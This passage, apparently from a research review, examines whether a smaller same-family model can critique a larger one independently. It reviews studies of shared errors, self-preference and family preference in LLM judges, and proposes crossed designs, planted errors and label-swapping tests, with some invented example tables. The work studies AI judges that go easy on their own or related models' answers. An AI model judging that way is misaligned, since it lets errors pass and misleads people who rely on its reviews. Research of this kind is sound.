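| Weaker | 30% | 0.40 | 67% |
| Weaker, with less similar errors | 30% | 0.24 | 52% |

If both critics have the same correlation with the subject, the weaker critic fails on more of the subject's errors than one as strong as the subject. It would fail on fewer only if its correlation fell from 0.40 to below 0.24.

A critic that would have given a different wrong answer may still object to a mistake, and here the weaker relative probably has an advantage. In Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face data, agreement on wrong answers fell by about two points for each standard deviation of difference in the models' sizes. For a subject one standard deviation above average in accuracy, a critic one standard deviation below average gave the same wrong answer on about seven points fewer of their joint errors than a critic as accurate as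 the subject did.

Together, the two effects might reduce agreement on joint errors from, say, 60% to 51%. If each critic objects whenever its answer differs from the subject's, the equal critic would miss 52% × 60% = 31% of the subject's errors, and the weaker one 67% × 51% = 34%. These miss rates are so close that a slightly different correlation would reverse their order. They are also rough, because they combine averages over many open models with error rates chosen for illustration.

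*When Does Verification Pay Off?* seems more favourable to using a weaker critic from the same family, since verifiers that were less accurate at solving the problems themselves accepted fewer of their family's wrong answers. But smaller models also rejected more right answers, so they may just have rejected more answers overall. The within-family averages also combine small models checking large ones with large models checking small ones, and only the first case resembles GPT-4o-mini criticising GPT-4o.

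The evidence doesn't support treating a smaller model from the same family as a more independent critic just because it is weaker. It may choose different wrong answers from the model it critiques more often than an equally capable model from that family would, but it also fails on more questions. Which effect is larger depends on the two models and the task, so results from other families can't establish which is larger for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

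## Family preference: when the critic goes easy on familiar text

*Family preference* is a critic's tendency to favour text from related models more than the text's quality justifies. It may lead the critic to let a mistake pass that it could have recognised. When the critic favours its own text in this way, researchers call it *self-preference*.

A critic with a family preference would accept the wrong enzyme only when a related model wrote the paragraph, while a critic that shares the subject's error would accept it from any model. Rewording the paragraph might remove the preference but wouldn't correct a shared error.

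Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) that models rated their own text more highly, and that this self-preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text. They compared a judge's scores for its own text with its scores for other models' text. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues point out in *Play Favorites* (2025) that a judge whose answers really are better would look biased on this measure.

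### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, faced the same problem when they measured family preference, and found a way around it. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family picked the better of two answers to each of 194 open-ended prompts. Across six pairs of families, both orders of presentation and four judges, this gave 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own text, so any favouritism was towards another model in the same family.

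In each comparison, the judge divides one point between two answers. An answer gets the whole point if it wins in both orders, and each answer gets half if the judge's choice changes with the order. A judge's average support for the four families is therefore always 50%. The table compares each judge's support for its own family with two baselines.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's support for other families | Difference | Other judges' support for this family | Difference |
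|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 46.0% | +16.0 | 54.4% | +7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 48.6% | +5.6 | 50.9% | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 48.6% | +5.7 | 45.9% | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 50.1% | −0.4 | 42.1% | +7.6 |

(Rounding explains small discrepancies.)

The first difference column compares each judge's scores across families, so it reflects differences in answer quality as well as bias. The other judges also scored Qwen's answers high and Yi's low. The Qwen judge's higher scores for Qwen's answers were therefore well founded, though they make it look strongly biased in that column. The Yi judge looks fair there because it scored Yi's weak answers almost as high as the rest.

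The last column avoids this problem by comparing judges on the same family's answers, since the quality of those answers doesn't depend on the judge. The Qwen and Yi judges were equally partial, each giving its own family 7.6 points more than the other judges did.

The algebra is short. Let P(j, c) be judge j's average support for family c:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + g(j, c)

Here b(c) is how much better or worse than average the family's answers are, and g(j, c) is the extra support from this particular judge. Both average out to zero across families, so for family f:

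- difference within one judge = 4/3 × (b(f) + g(f, f))
- difference between judges = 4/3 × g(f, f)

Only the first measure includes b, the quality of the answers. For Qwen, quality adds 8.4 points to the true difference of 7.6, giving 16.0. For Yi, it subtracts 8.0 points and hides the preference completely. Across the four families, the correlation with the overall strength of the family's answers was 0.95 for the first measure and −0.24 for the second.

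The average lift, which is the gap between related and unrelated judges, was 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). This overstates how far the Qwen judge departed from a fair verdict, because the unrelated judges weren't neutral either. The Llama, Gemma and Yi judges favoured their own families, partly at Qwen's expense.

Awuni and colleagues also checked whether a remaining difference in quality could explain the lift. Two people compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266. Adding their verdicts to the analysis hardly changed the family effect. This evidence is useful because the verdicts don't come from the models under study, but people who disagree on a third of the pairs may also miss small differences in quality.

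The effect was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but its size ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It fell to 3.7 points without the Qwen judge, and was 4.6 points when the smaller models of each family were the judges. The paper doesn't specify whether small or large models wrote the answers, so the 4.6-point figure may not apply to a small model judging text from a larger model in the same family.

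The scoring method probably also diluted the effect. The judges changed their choice in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and each of these pairs counted as a tie. The lift was 21.1 points among the remaining pairs, but the steadier judges, especially Qwen, carry more weight there. Order matters less for a critic in a self-critique loop because it normally reads one answer at a time.

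### Why familiar text might score higher

Text from a model in the judge's own family may simply be easier for the judge to predict. Awuni and colleagues measured this for the first 400 characters of each answer. On average, the judges gave each token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from other families.

The researchers then added predictability to a statistical model of the judges' choices that already included quality, length and similarity of style. The coefficient for belonging to the same family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Before the adjustment, an answer from a model in the judge's family had about 35% higher odds of winning than one from an unrelated model. Afterwards, its odds were about 12% higher, which was still statistically significant.

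We can't conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because similar training could separately make a relative's text more predictable and more to the judge's taste. Predictable text may also be better, for example because it's clearer. Coefficients in this kind of statistical model can also change when researchers add a variable that explains none of the effect. As Awuni and colleagues suggest, a better test would vary how predictable the answers are while keeping their quality the same.

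*When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that verifiers accepted more wrong answers when the text was more predictable to them. This helps answer the objection that verifiers were just rewarding correctness, since these answers were wrong. But a verifier that would have made the same mistake is also likely to find it predictable, so the result could reflect shared errors as well as a preference for familiar text.

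### Commercial models as judges

Awuni and colleagues tested only open models. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who worked at Amazon Web Services, included GPT and Claude models. Nine models answered 596 prompts, and the same nine scored all 5,364 answers on six qualities, such as completeness and logical correctness. Three people also rated each answer. The analysis predicted a judge's score as follows:

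judge's score = judge's general leniency + sensitivity × human score + bonus for own text + bonus for own family + adjustment for the quality being rated

The human score serves as the baseline, as the other judges' scores did in *Who Judges Matters*. If people rate two answers equally but the judge gives a higher score to the one from its own model family, the difference goes into the family bonus. A judge that scores all answers generously doesn't look biased, because the formula accounts for general leniency separately.

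The GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The study's two GPT models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so one test had a cheaper OpenAI model score GPT-4o. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing GPT-4o-mini as a judge of GPT-4o, although GPT-4o-mini was not among the judges.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe many of the biases as small, but even a small bonus could change a ranking because most of the judges' average scores fell between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, for instance, might differ by only 0.02, about the size of the bonus that some judges gave their own text.

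This method depends on the human ratings. If a GPT answer is better than the human raters realize, a GPT judge that scores it accurately will look biased. The three raters often gave the same rating, but mostly because nearly all the answers were good. After correcting for chance, their agreement averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, replacing the human ratings with scores from judges outside the family, and found similar family biases.

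These results don't rule out shared errors, where the judge makes the same mistake as the writer. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text more on logical correctness than on most other qualities. Shared errors would produce this pattern. If a judge repeats the mistake it made when writing an answer, it marks the answer as correct, people mark it as wrong, and the formula records the difference as favouritism. The same could happen with an answer from a related model. Either explanation means a critic misses more errors, but disguising the author could fix only leniency.

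Llama models showed no family preference in this study and the smallest family preference in *Who Judges Matters*. The difference in method may explain some of this gap. A judge that must choose between two answers may show a slight preference that disappears when it can give both nearly full marks.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) found only small shifts when comparing two small commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5. The models decided which of two answers showed more of a trait, such as politeness, humour or factual correctness, but didn't rate quality. The researchers turned these decisions into a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly each tested model showed each of 40 traits.

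They then subtracted Claude's score from Gemini's, and compared the difference for each family with the difference for GPT models, which belong to neither. If both favoured their own families, the difference relative to GPT models should be positive for Gemini models and negative for Claude models. The averages were +0.02 and −0.02, in the expected direction but close to zero.

An average over 40 traits can hide larger differences on individual traits, and some traits, such as more emojis or more formal language, have no obvious effect on an answer's quality. Factual correctness is the trait closest to a critic's work, and its differences were −0.01 for Gemini models and −0.10 for Claude models. Claude-Haiku-4.5 therefore rated Claude models as more accurate than Gemini did, even after allowing for how the two rated GPT models. This is one trait out of 40, so it's only a reason to look further.

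### A critic that was strict with itself

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang et al., 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict all this. GPT-6 Astra controlled robots by writing numerical movement commands, and with each one it stated what it was trying to do, such as closing the gripper around a block. Critics saw the task, the stated intention and camera images, and decided whether the action had succeeded. Human annotators judged 400 of these actions and found that 264 had failed and 136 had succeeded.

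Du and colleagues counted how many of the failed actions each critic accepted. The last column below shows the successful actions each critic rejected, calculated from its overall accuracy.

| Critic | Relation to Astra | Failed actions accepted | Successful actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Same model | 19 (7%) | 64 (47%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same family | 81 (31%) | 21 (15%) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Same family | 71 (27%) | 31 (23%) |
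| Claude Opus 5.5 | Another developer | 77 (29%) | About 33 (24%) |
| Muse Glimmer, trained on Astra's verdicts | Another developer | 34 (13%) | 61 (45%) |

Astra accepted fewer of its own failures than any other critic did. But it also rejected nearly half of its successes, so it may just have been strict in general. Some of these rejections may have been justified, because the annotators re-examined every case where Astra disagreed with them and sided with Astra in most. They didn't re-examine the cases where Astra agreed with them, so the review could only raise its score.

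The choice of test actions also helped Astra's score. Du and colleagues drew them from a dataset that Astra had labelled, taking three "failed" actions for every "achieved" one. They kept nearly all the actions labelled "failed" but only about one in twenty of those labelled "achieved". Failed actions that Astra had wrongly labelled "achieved" were therefore much less likely to be in the test than those it had caught, so its true miss rate is probably well above 7%.

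The comparison between the other critics is more informative, since nobody selected the actions by their verdicts. Sol and Terra, which belong to Astra's family, accepted about as many failures as Claude Opus 5.5, so there is no sign here that a cheaper model is more lenient toward a flagship model from its own family. But the critics mainly judged pictures of a robot, and the only text Astra wrote for them was a short statement of intent. If family preference comes from familiar text, this test may have included too little of it to show the effect.

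The last row concerns a different kind of relation. Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, accepted 67 of the failures before the researchers trained it on Astra's verdicts and 34 afterwards. Training on the subject's outputs was therefore followed by stricter judgements of the subject, not more lenient ones. The critic seems to have learned this strictness from Astra, though a training set with three failures for every success would encourage strictness whoever had labelled it.

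### When authors receive a valid correction

Self-preference could also do harm at the revision step if a model defends its own draft against a good comment. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini and three other mid-priced models. They used IFEval and its checking program, so no model had to judge whether a correction was right.

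1. A model writes a draft, and the program confirms that the draft breaks an instruction, for example by leaving out a required word.
2. The researchers generate small edits and keep one that fixes the problem without breaking any other instruction.
3. The author of the draft accepts or rejects the edit in the same conversation in which it wrote the draft.
4. A model from another family, which sees the draft without any information about its author, makes the same decision.

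Across 85 drafts, the model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%, a difference of −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). If models defended their own text, they should have rejected more of the edits to it than the other models did. Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 34 of the drafts. It rejected 13.7% of the edits to them, compared with 8.8% for the other models, but a gap that small could easily be chance. The comparison also depends on which outside model made the decision. Authors in all four families rejected 14–18% of edits, while the outside models' rates ranged from 9% to 44%, so most of the variation between families came from how strict the outside models were.

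The authors' reasons for rejecting edits also showed little sign of defensiveness. In 38 of 39 cases, the stated reason was a fault in the edit, such as a required name that spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme. In the other case, it was a preference for the original. These reasons are weaker evidence than the rejection rates, because GPT-4o-mini sorted them into categories and a model's stated reason may not be its real one.

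The experiment tested how a model responds to a correction, not how leniently a critic judges an answer from its own model family. It also used simple instructions with clear-cut fixes, so a model might still resist criticism of its draft's style or argument. *Feedback Friction* found that models often ignored correct feedback, but it didn't compare them with models that hadn't written the answers, so their resistance can't be attributed to authorship.

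### From scores to written critiques

Scores and rankings may overstate how much family preference affects a critique. When a judge chooses between two similar answers, a slight preference can decide the result. A critic reads a single answer, and preference is less likely to affect how it treats a clear mistake, such as a wrong digit in a sum. The critic's prompt may also ask for flaws, which encourages objections regardless of which model wrote the answer. Preference therefore probably matters more for essays and summaries than for arithmetic. *Who Judges Matters* tested only open-ended prompts, so it can't show whether this is true.

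Scores may also hide leniency when a critic mentions a serious mistake but calls it minor or surrounds it with praise. The subject may then leave the mistake uncorrected, yet an evaluator who only counts objections would credit the critic with catching it. To detect this leniency, the evaluator would have to compare how severely critics describe the same fault in answers from models related and unrelated to them.

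We can roughly estimate how much leniency would matter using the earlier example of a subject with 80% accuracy. Suppose family preference makes the critic withhold one in ten of its objections, justified or not.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers with an objection | Points repaired | Points spoiled | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 2.4 | +1.6 |
| One in ten objections withheld | 36% | 9% | 3.6 | 2.2 | +1.4 |
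| Only justified objections withheld | 36% | 10% | 3.6 | 2.4 | +1.2 |

If the critic withholds one objection in ten, whether or not the objection is right, the results change little because it also raises fewer false alarms. For a subject with 90% accuracy, where this critic made results worse, the leniency would even reduce the damage slightly. Leniency does more harm when it affects only real mistakes, but the loss is still small compared with what strongly correlated errors can cause. The one-in-ten figure is an assumption, since the 6.7-point lift for judges can't be converted into a number of missing objections.

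Evaluators who use scores can limit family preference by keeping the lower of two judges' scores. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, where GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored explanations written by several models, including themselves. GPT-5.4 therefore couldn't raise its own result above Gemini's score by being lenient, but the method also kept any mistakes by the harsher judge. Evaluators can't apply this rule to a critic's written comments, because there is no lower value to keep.

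Few of these studies examined critiques directly. *Pride and Prejudice*, a 2024 study by Wenda Xu and colleagues, comes closest to a full loop because its models repeatedly refined their own text. According to Guey and Bougault, self-preference grew during refinement in translation, constrained writing and reasoning. In a loop with several rounds, the critic's rating of the text could therefore rise faster than the text's quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that the study assumed models and people use the rating scale in the same way, so a model that rates all text generously could have looked biased toward its own.

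*AgentRoboCritic* also required its critics to name the type of failure and write a short explanation, in addition to giving a verdict. In a trial with a robot watering a plant, Du and colleagues gave Astra's comments on a failed attempt back to Astra, which succeeded on its next try. A control attempt without the comments failed. This shows that a model can write a useful critique of its own work, but one run of each is too few to show how often it will.

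These critique experiments mostly test a model reviewing its own work. To find out whether GPT-4o-mini goes easy on GPT-4o, an evaluator would need GPT-4o-mini's comments on GPT-4o's answers and on equally flawed answers by an unrelated model, plus an unrelated critic's comments on both sets.

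## Testing whether the critic's judgement is independent

Those four sets of comments make up a *crossed design*, in which every critic reviews every subject's answers. It shows whether critics miss more mistakes than otherwise expected when reviewing models in their own family. An evaluator who finds this effect needs further tests to tell whether it comes from shared errors or from leniency towards familiar text. It makes sense to run the competence pilot first, since a critic that misses nearly everything can't reveal a difference between subjects.

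### Two subjects and two critics

The simplest version has two families, each with one subject and one small critic. With current models, the critics could be GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and the subjects GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Both critics read the same saved answers, with the same prompt and without the answer key. The evaluator then uses the key to find the wrong answers and calculates four miss rates. Here is an invented example:

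| | Wrong answers by subject A | Wrong answers by subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 55% missed (same family) | 40% missed |
| Critic B | 42% missed | 50% missed (same family) |

family effect = (55 − 40) − (42 − 50) = 23 points

Critic A's miss rate is 15 points higher on errors from subject A, its related model, than on errors from subject B. This alone could mean that subject A makes subtler mistakes. But critic B's miss rate is 8 points lower on subject A's errors than on subject B's, so subject A's mistakes seem, if anything, easier to find.

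The subtraction works if each miss rate is roughly a sum of three parts:

miss rate = critic's general leniency + difficulty of the subject's errors + extra misses when the two are related

The first two parts cancel out, as they do when *Who Judges Matters* compares judges on the same answers. This leaves the sum of both critics' extra misses, which averages 11.5 points per critic. The four numbers aren't enough to work out each critic's share.

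An evaluator who cares about only one critic can add a third, unrelated critic as a baseline. Suppose critic A misses 55% of subject A's errors and 40% of subject B's, while critic C misses 44% and 47%. Critic A's share of the effect is then (55 − 40) − (44 − 47) = 18 points, and critic B's share is the remaining 5.

The critics should be about equally skilled, even though general leniency cancels out. A critic that misses 95% of all errors has almost no room to miss more when a related model makes them, and a much stronger critic may do well on the subtle errors that one subject makes. Song's study of cross-model review had Claude Opus 4.6 write all the texts and compared its reviews with those of GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. Because there was only one author and the reviewers differed in strength, the study couldn't separate the effect of using another model from the effect of using a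 better one. The reviewers also had different system instructions, which a test should avoid too.

Even a well-matched test covers only four models. If subject A makes mostly algebra mistakes and critic A happens to be poor at algebra, the result will look like a family effect even if their common origin isn't the cause. Calculating the effect separately for each question type helps detect this, and adding more model families helps more.

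### How many wrong answers the test needs

Only wrong answers count towards a miss rate, and the family effect combines the chance errors of four such rates. Treating the cells as independent, with n wrong answers in each:

standard error = √((0.55 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.58 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ n)

| Wrong answers per cell | Questions for a subject with 80% accuracy | Standard error | 95% interval around 23 points |
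|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 250 | 14 points | −4 to 50 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 7 points | 9 to 37 |

With 50 wrong answers per cell, even an apparent effect of 23 points could be due to chance. With 200, chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the true effect could still be anywhere from modest to very large. A subject with 90% accuracy needs 2,000 questions to produce 200 errors.

Detecting smaller effects takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points, the evaluator needs about 770 wrong answers per cell, or 3,850 questions at 80% accuracy. A test with 200 wrong answers per cell that finds no effect therefore rules out only a large one. It helps to state the smallest effect a test could detect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) does this for a comparison of ways to reduce bias in judges. With 400 pairs of answers, it could detect differences of about 4–5 points,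 but it compared two rates at a time instead of four.

The uncertainty may be lower than the table suggests because both critics read the same answers. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error with 200 wrong answers falls from 7 points to about 5. The evaluator can calculate the standard error properly by repeatedly drawing whole questions at random, each with all its answers and comments, and measuring how much the family effect varies between draws.

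The critics' false-alarm rates need to be compared in the same way, and 200 correct answers per subject are enough for this. That brings the total to 1,600 critiques, which cost less than a dollar at GPT-4o-mini's prices. Generating the answers costs more, about $18 for 1,000 answers from Claude Opus 5.5.

### Subtracting gold judgements

Many tasks have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared a judge's verdicts on its own answers with those of a panel of other models, which they call gold judgements. Their measure is the DBG score, named after the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

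DBG score = share of comparisons the judge's own answers win according to the judge − share they win according to the panel

In one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B awarded its own answers 52.3% of the wins. This was more than the 50.0% that the Llama model awarded them but less than the panel's 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score was slightly negative and didn't indicate self-preference.

The score's reliability depends on the panel's, which consisted of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 pairs of answers by two Llama models, the panel gave the larger model 66% of the wins and people gave it 63%. These totals are close, but the panel and the people chose the same winner in only 74 of the 100 pairs, so many disagreements cancelled out.

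An evaluator can't use this panel to test GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o-mini would supply a third of the standard for its own verdicts. The panel members should also be unrelated to the models being tested. Chen and colleagues tried to choose judges of a different type from the panel, but one judge, Gemma, comes from Google, as does Gemini, which is on the panel.

With an answer key, the equivalent score is the share of answers the critic accepts minus the share that are right. For a subject with accuracy a, this works out as:

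excess acceptance = (1 − a) × miss rate − a × false-alarm rate

For a subject with 80% accuracy, a critic with a 60% miss rate and a 15% false-alarm rate scores 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.15 = 0. It accepts the right number of answers, but out of every 100 it accepts 12 wrong ones and rejects 12 correct ones, so the two error rates should be kept separate.

Poor judgement can also produce a high DBG score without any bias. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, scored 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers half the wins, so it would score 42 points if the panel gave those answers only 8% of wins.

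### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, developed a control for this problem, the Evaluator Quality Baseline. It considers only questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong or worse than a reference answer:

1. The judge compares its own bad answer with the reference answer, and the researchers record the probability that it votes for its own.
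2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's bad answer to the same question, and the judge compares that with the same reference.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first and average the difference over all the questions.

If the judge simply can't tell good answers from bad ones, it will vote for both bad answers equally often, and the difference will be about zero. A positive difference means that it favours its own. These are some of the results:

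| Judge | Test | Votes for its own bad answer | Excess over another model's bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

The smallest Qwen model voted for its own bad answers half the time, the rate expected by chance, and did the same for other models' bad answers. Over 37,448 comparisons, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But models differed widely, and some larger ones, especially from the Qwen2.5 line, still clearly favoured their own wrong answers.

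The baseline can't ensure that two bad answers are equally convincing, since one might contain an obvious slip and the other a plausible misconception. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and again using only models with similar overall accuracy. The conclusions held, though with more uncertainty.

An evaluator can pair each wrong answer from a model related to the critic with an unrelated model's wrong answer to the same question. The most useful pairs are those in which both models give the same wrong answer. A critic that shares the misconception should accept both, so a higher miss rate on the related model's answers suggests leniency towards that model's text. If the 23-point effect disappears in these pairs, shared errors are the more likely explanation.

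Such pairs are scarce. If two subjects are each 80% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both fail on about 104 of 1,000 questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, that yields about 62 pairs, so collecting 200 pairs would take about 3,200 questions. These questions may also have an unusually tempting wrong answer that nearly every critic accepts, which would make a difference hard to detect.

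An easier test is to have the critics answer the questions themselves, in separate calls, and group the subjects' wrong answers by whether the critic answered correctly. If critics accept more wrong answers from their own model family mainly when they made the same mistake, that suggests shared errors. If they still do so on questions they answered correctly, that suggests leniency. The grouping is imperfect because a critic that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on another attempt.

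For tasks without an answer key, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing answers of similar quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models and kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They calculated how often a judge picked its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted how often it picked the designated answer in a pair from two other models.

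Self-preference ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nine models favoured other models' answers over their own. A test for family effects should therefore look for bias in either direction. A critic that is unusually strict with models from its own family isn't independent either, although this affects the loop differently.

Yang and colleagues' baseline can't fully remove general preferences for style, although they say it removes these too. It uses only other models' answers, so if a judge likes bullet points and also writes more of them than other models do, this preference will still count as self-preference.

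### Hiding and swapping author labels

A critic may also respond to what the prompt tells it about the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated this effect from any response to the text itself. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences, and repeated the task 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence. Because every model chose from the same sentences, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

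When the judges saw no label, seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the difference was only 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

In the labelled experiment, each judge scored 40 pairs of selections. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had rated about equally without labels. The judge scored every selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", and the researchers repeated this three times. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, whichever model had made them. The true source made almost no difference (0.02 points).

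Compared with their scores without labels, six judges raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the scores of selections labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

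Labels may matter less when an answer is clearly right or wrong. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 review earlier judgements for bias and then decide again. They labelled the earlier judgement either as the model's own or as an external model's. Across seven tests with 500 examples each, results differed by at most 0.8 points between the two labels. Most of these tests had a correct answer, while Chae and colleagues' judges rated stories, which may explain why the two studies disagree. But Yin and colleagues swapped the labels on only one model, so GPT-4o-mini could respond differently.

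Evaluators can run the same critique prompt in three versions that label the answer differently: one names no author, one says "your own answer" and one says "another language model's answer". If the miss rate changes while the answers stay the same, the critic is reacting to the label, and the simplest remedy is to leave it out. If the miss rate doesn't change, the critic may still recognise a familiar style. It is best to avoid model names in this test because the critic could also react to a model's reputation. Neither study tested a label such as "an answer from a larger model in your family", which would be closest to GPT-4o-mini reviewing GPT-4o.

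### Rewording answers and planting errors

To test whether the critic is reacting to style, the evaluator can have a model from a third family reword all the answers and then repeat the crossed design. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite answers in an "attractive" or humorous style. The DBG score of the Llama-3.1-8B base model fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9. Some of the apparent preference seems to come from style, though rewriting may also have changed how easy the answers were to compare.

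If rewording reduces the family effect from 23 points to around 5, familiarity with the text is probably the main cause. If the effect stays near 23, shared errors are more likely. To check that the rewording hasn't corrected mistakes or added new ones, the evaluator should compare the final answers with the key and read a sample of the reasoning. Rewording can also make errors easier for every critic to find, so the evaluator should look at the change in the family effect rather than in a single miss rate.

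If a critic favours heavy formatting and a related model happens to use it, the result will look like family preference. Removing the formatting from every answer avoids this, even without a full rewrite. Soumik gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bold type and lists. Four judges preferred the formatted version by 40 to 76 percentage points, while GPT-4o preferred it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73–97% for those four judges.

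*Planted errors* can make the subjects' mistakes equally hard to detect. The evaluator takes correct answers from both subjects and inserts the same mistake in each, such as the wrong enzyme or a changed digit. If the critic still misses more of them in the related model's text, the difficulty of the mistakes can't explain the gap. Planting also provides more errors from the same questions, since 1,000 questions at 80% accuracy give 800 correct answers to alter but only 200 natural errors.

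But planted errors are a poor test for shared errors, because the subject didn't make them. A critic might catch every changed digit and still accept misconceptions it shares with the subject. Detection also varies with the kind of error. In Song's experiment on fresh-session reviews, Claude Opus 4.6 found 48% of planted factual errors but only 13% of planted errors where the text overlooked the setting it would be used in.

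Song's scoring matched each objection to a planted error by location and wording, so it counted an objection to a genuine error that nobody had planted as a false alarm. Reading a sample of the unmatched objections shows how often this happens.

### Controls for the revision

The tests so far measure the critic's objections. An evaluator who also reports how much the loop improves the subject's answers needs separate controls for the revision step. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) points out that studies of self-correction often remove the feedback entirely, so they can't separate the effect of revising from the effect of the feedback's content.

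The competence pilot includes a baseline in which the subject revises without any critique. *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) also uses this baseline to test a tiny critic, Qwen3-0.6B. A loop that revises only after an objection adds a further complication, because the objection itself signals to the subject which answers to reconsider.

To separate these effects, the evaluator can give three different messages about the same answers. Suppose the critic objects to 80 of the subject's 200 wrong answers and 80 of its 800 right ones. The subject revises these 160 answers three times, starting from the saved first answer each time. The results below are invented:

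| Message to the subject | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check your answer" | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| A critique taken from another question | 18 | 22 | −4 |
| The critic's comments | 40 | 24 | +16 |

The bare request to check, without the critic's comments, produced a net gain of 8 right answers, half the total gain of 16. The critic contributed to this half only by choosing which answers to send back, which a verifier could do as well. Adding the critic's comments repaired 20 more wrong answers but spoiled 12 more right ones, which accounts for the other 8.

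The critique from another question is a placebo, as it has the tone and length of a real critique but no relevant content. If it had worked as well as the real critiques, the subject would have been responding to the form of the criticism, not its content. The placebo makes the results worse, so the relevant content appears to matter. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) applies the same test to small code models.

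The choice of placebo can affect the result. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examined why small models repeat an action that has just failed. As a control, it replaced the record of the failed action with a record of a different failure. This removed most of the effect, but some remained because the two actions shared most of their text. A placebo critique should therefore come from a question on a different topic, since a critique of a similar maths problem might contain useful advice. It should also be about as long as the real critique.

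The subject can also review its own answers in a fresh call, as another baseline. If the subject misses 58% of its own errors, related critic A misses 55% and unrelated critic B misses 42%, then critic A catches only slightly more errors than self-review does. Without critic B, the evaluator couldn't tell whether critic A missed so many because it is related to the subject or because it is small.

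The overlap between two critics' findings needs the same kind of baseline. In Song's study of cross-model review, two fresh reviews by Claude had an overlap of 52%, meaning that both found 52% of the planted errors that either found. The overlap between Claude and the other models was 37–46%. This suggests that a different model finds somewhat different errors, but the comparison is only descriptive, and even two reviews by the same model were far from identical.

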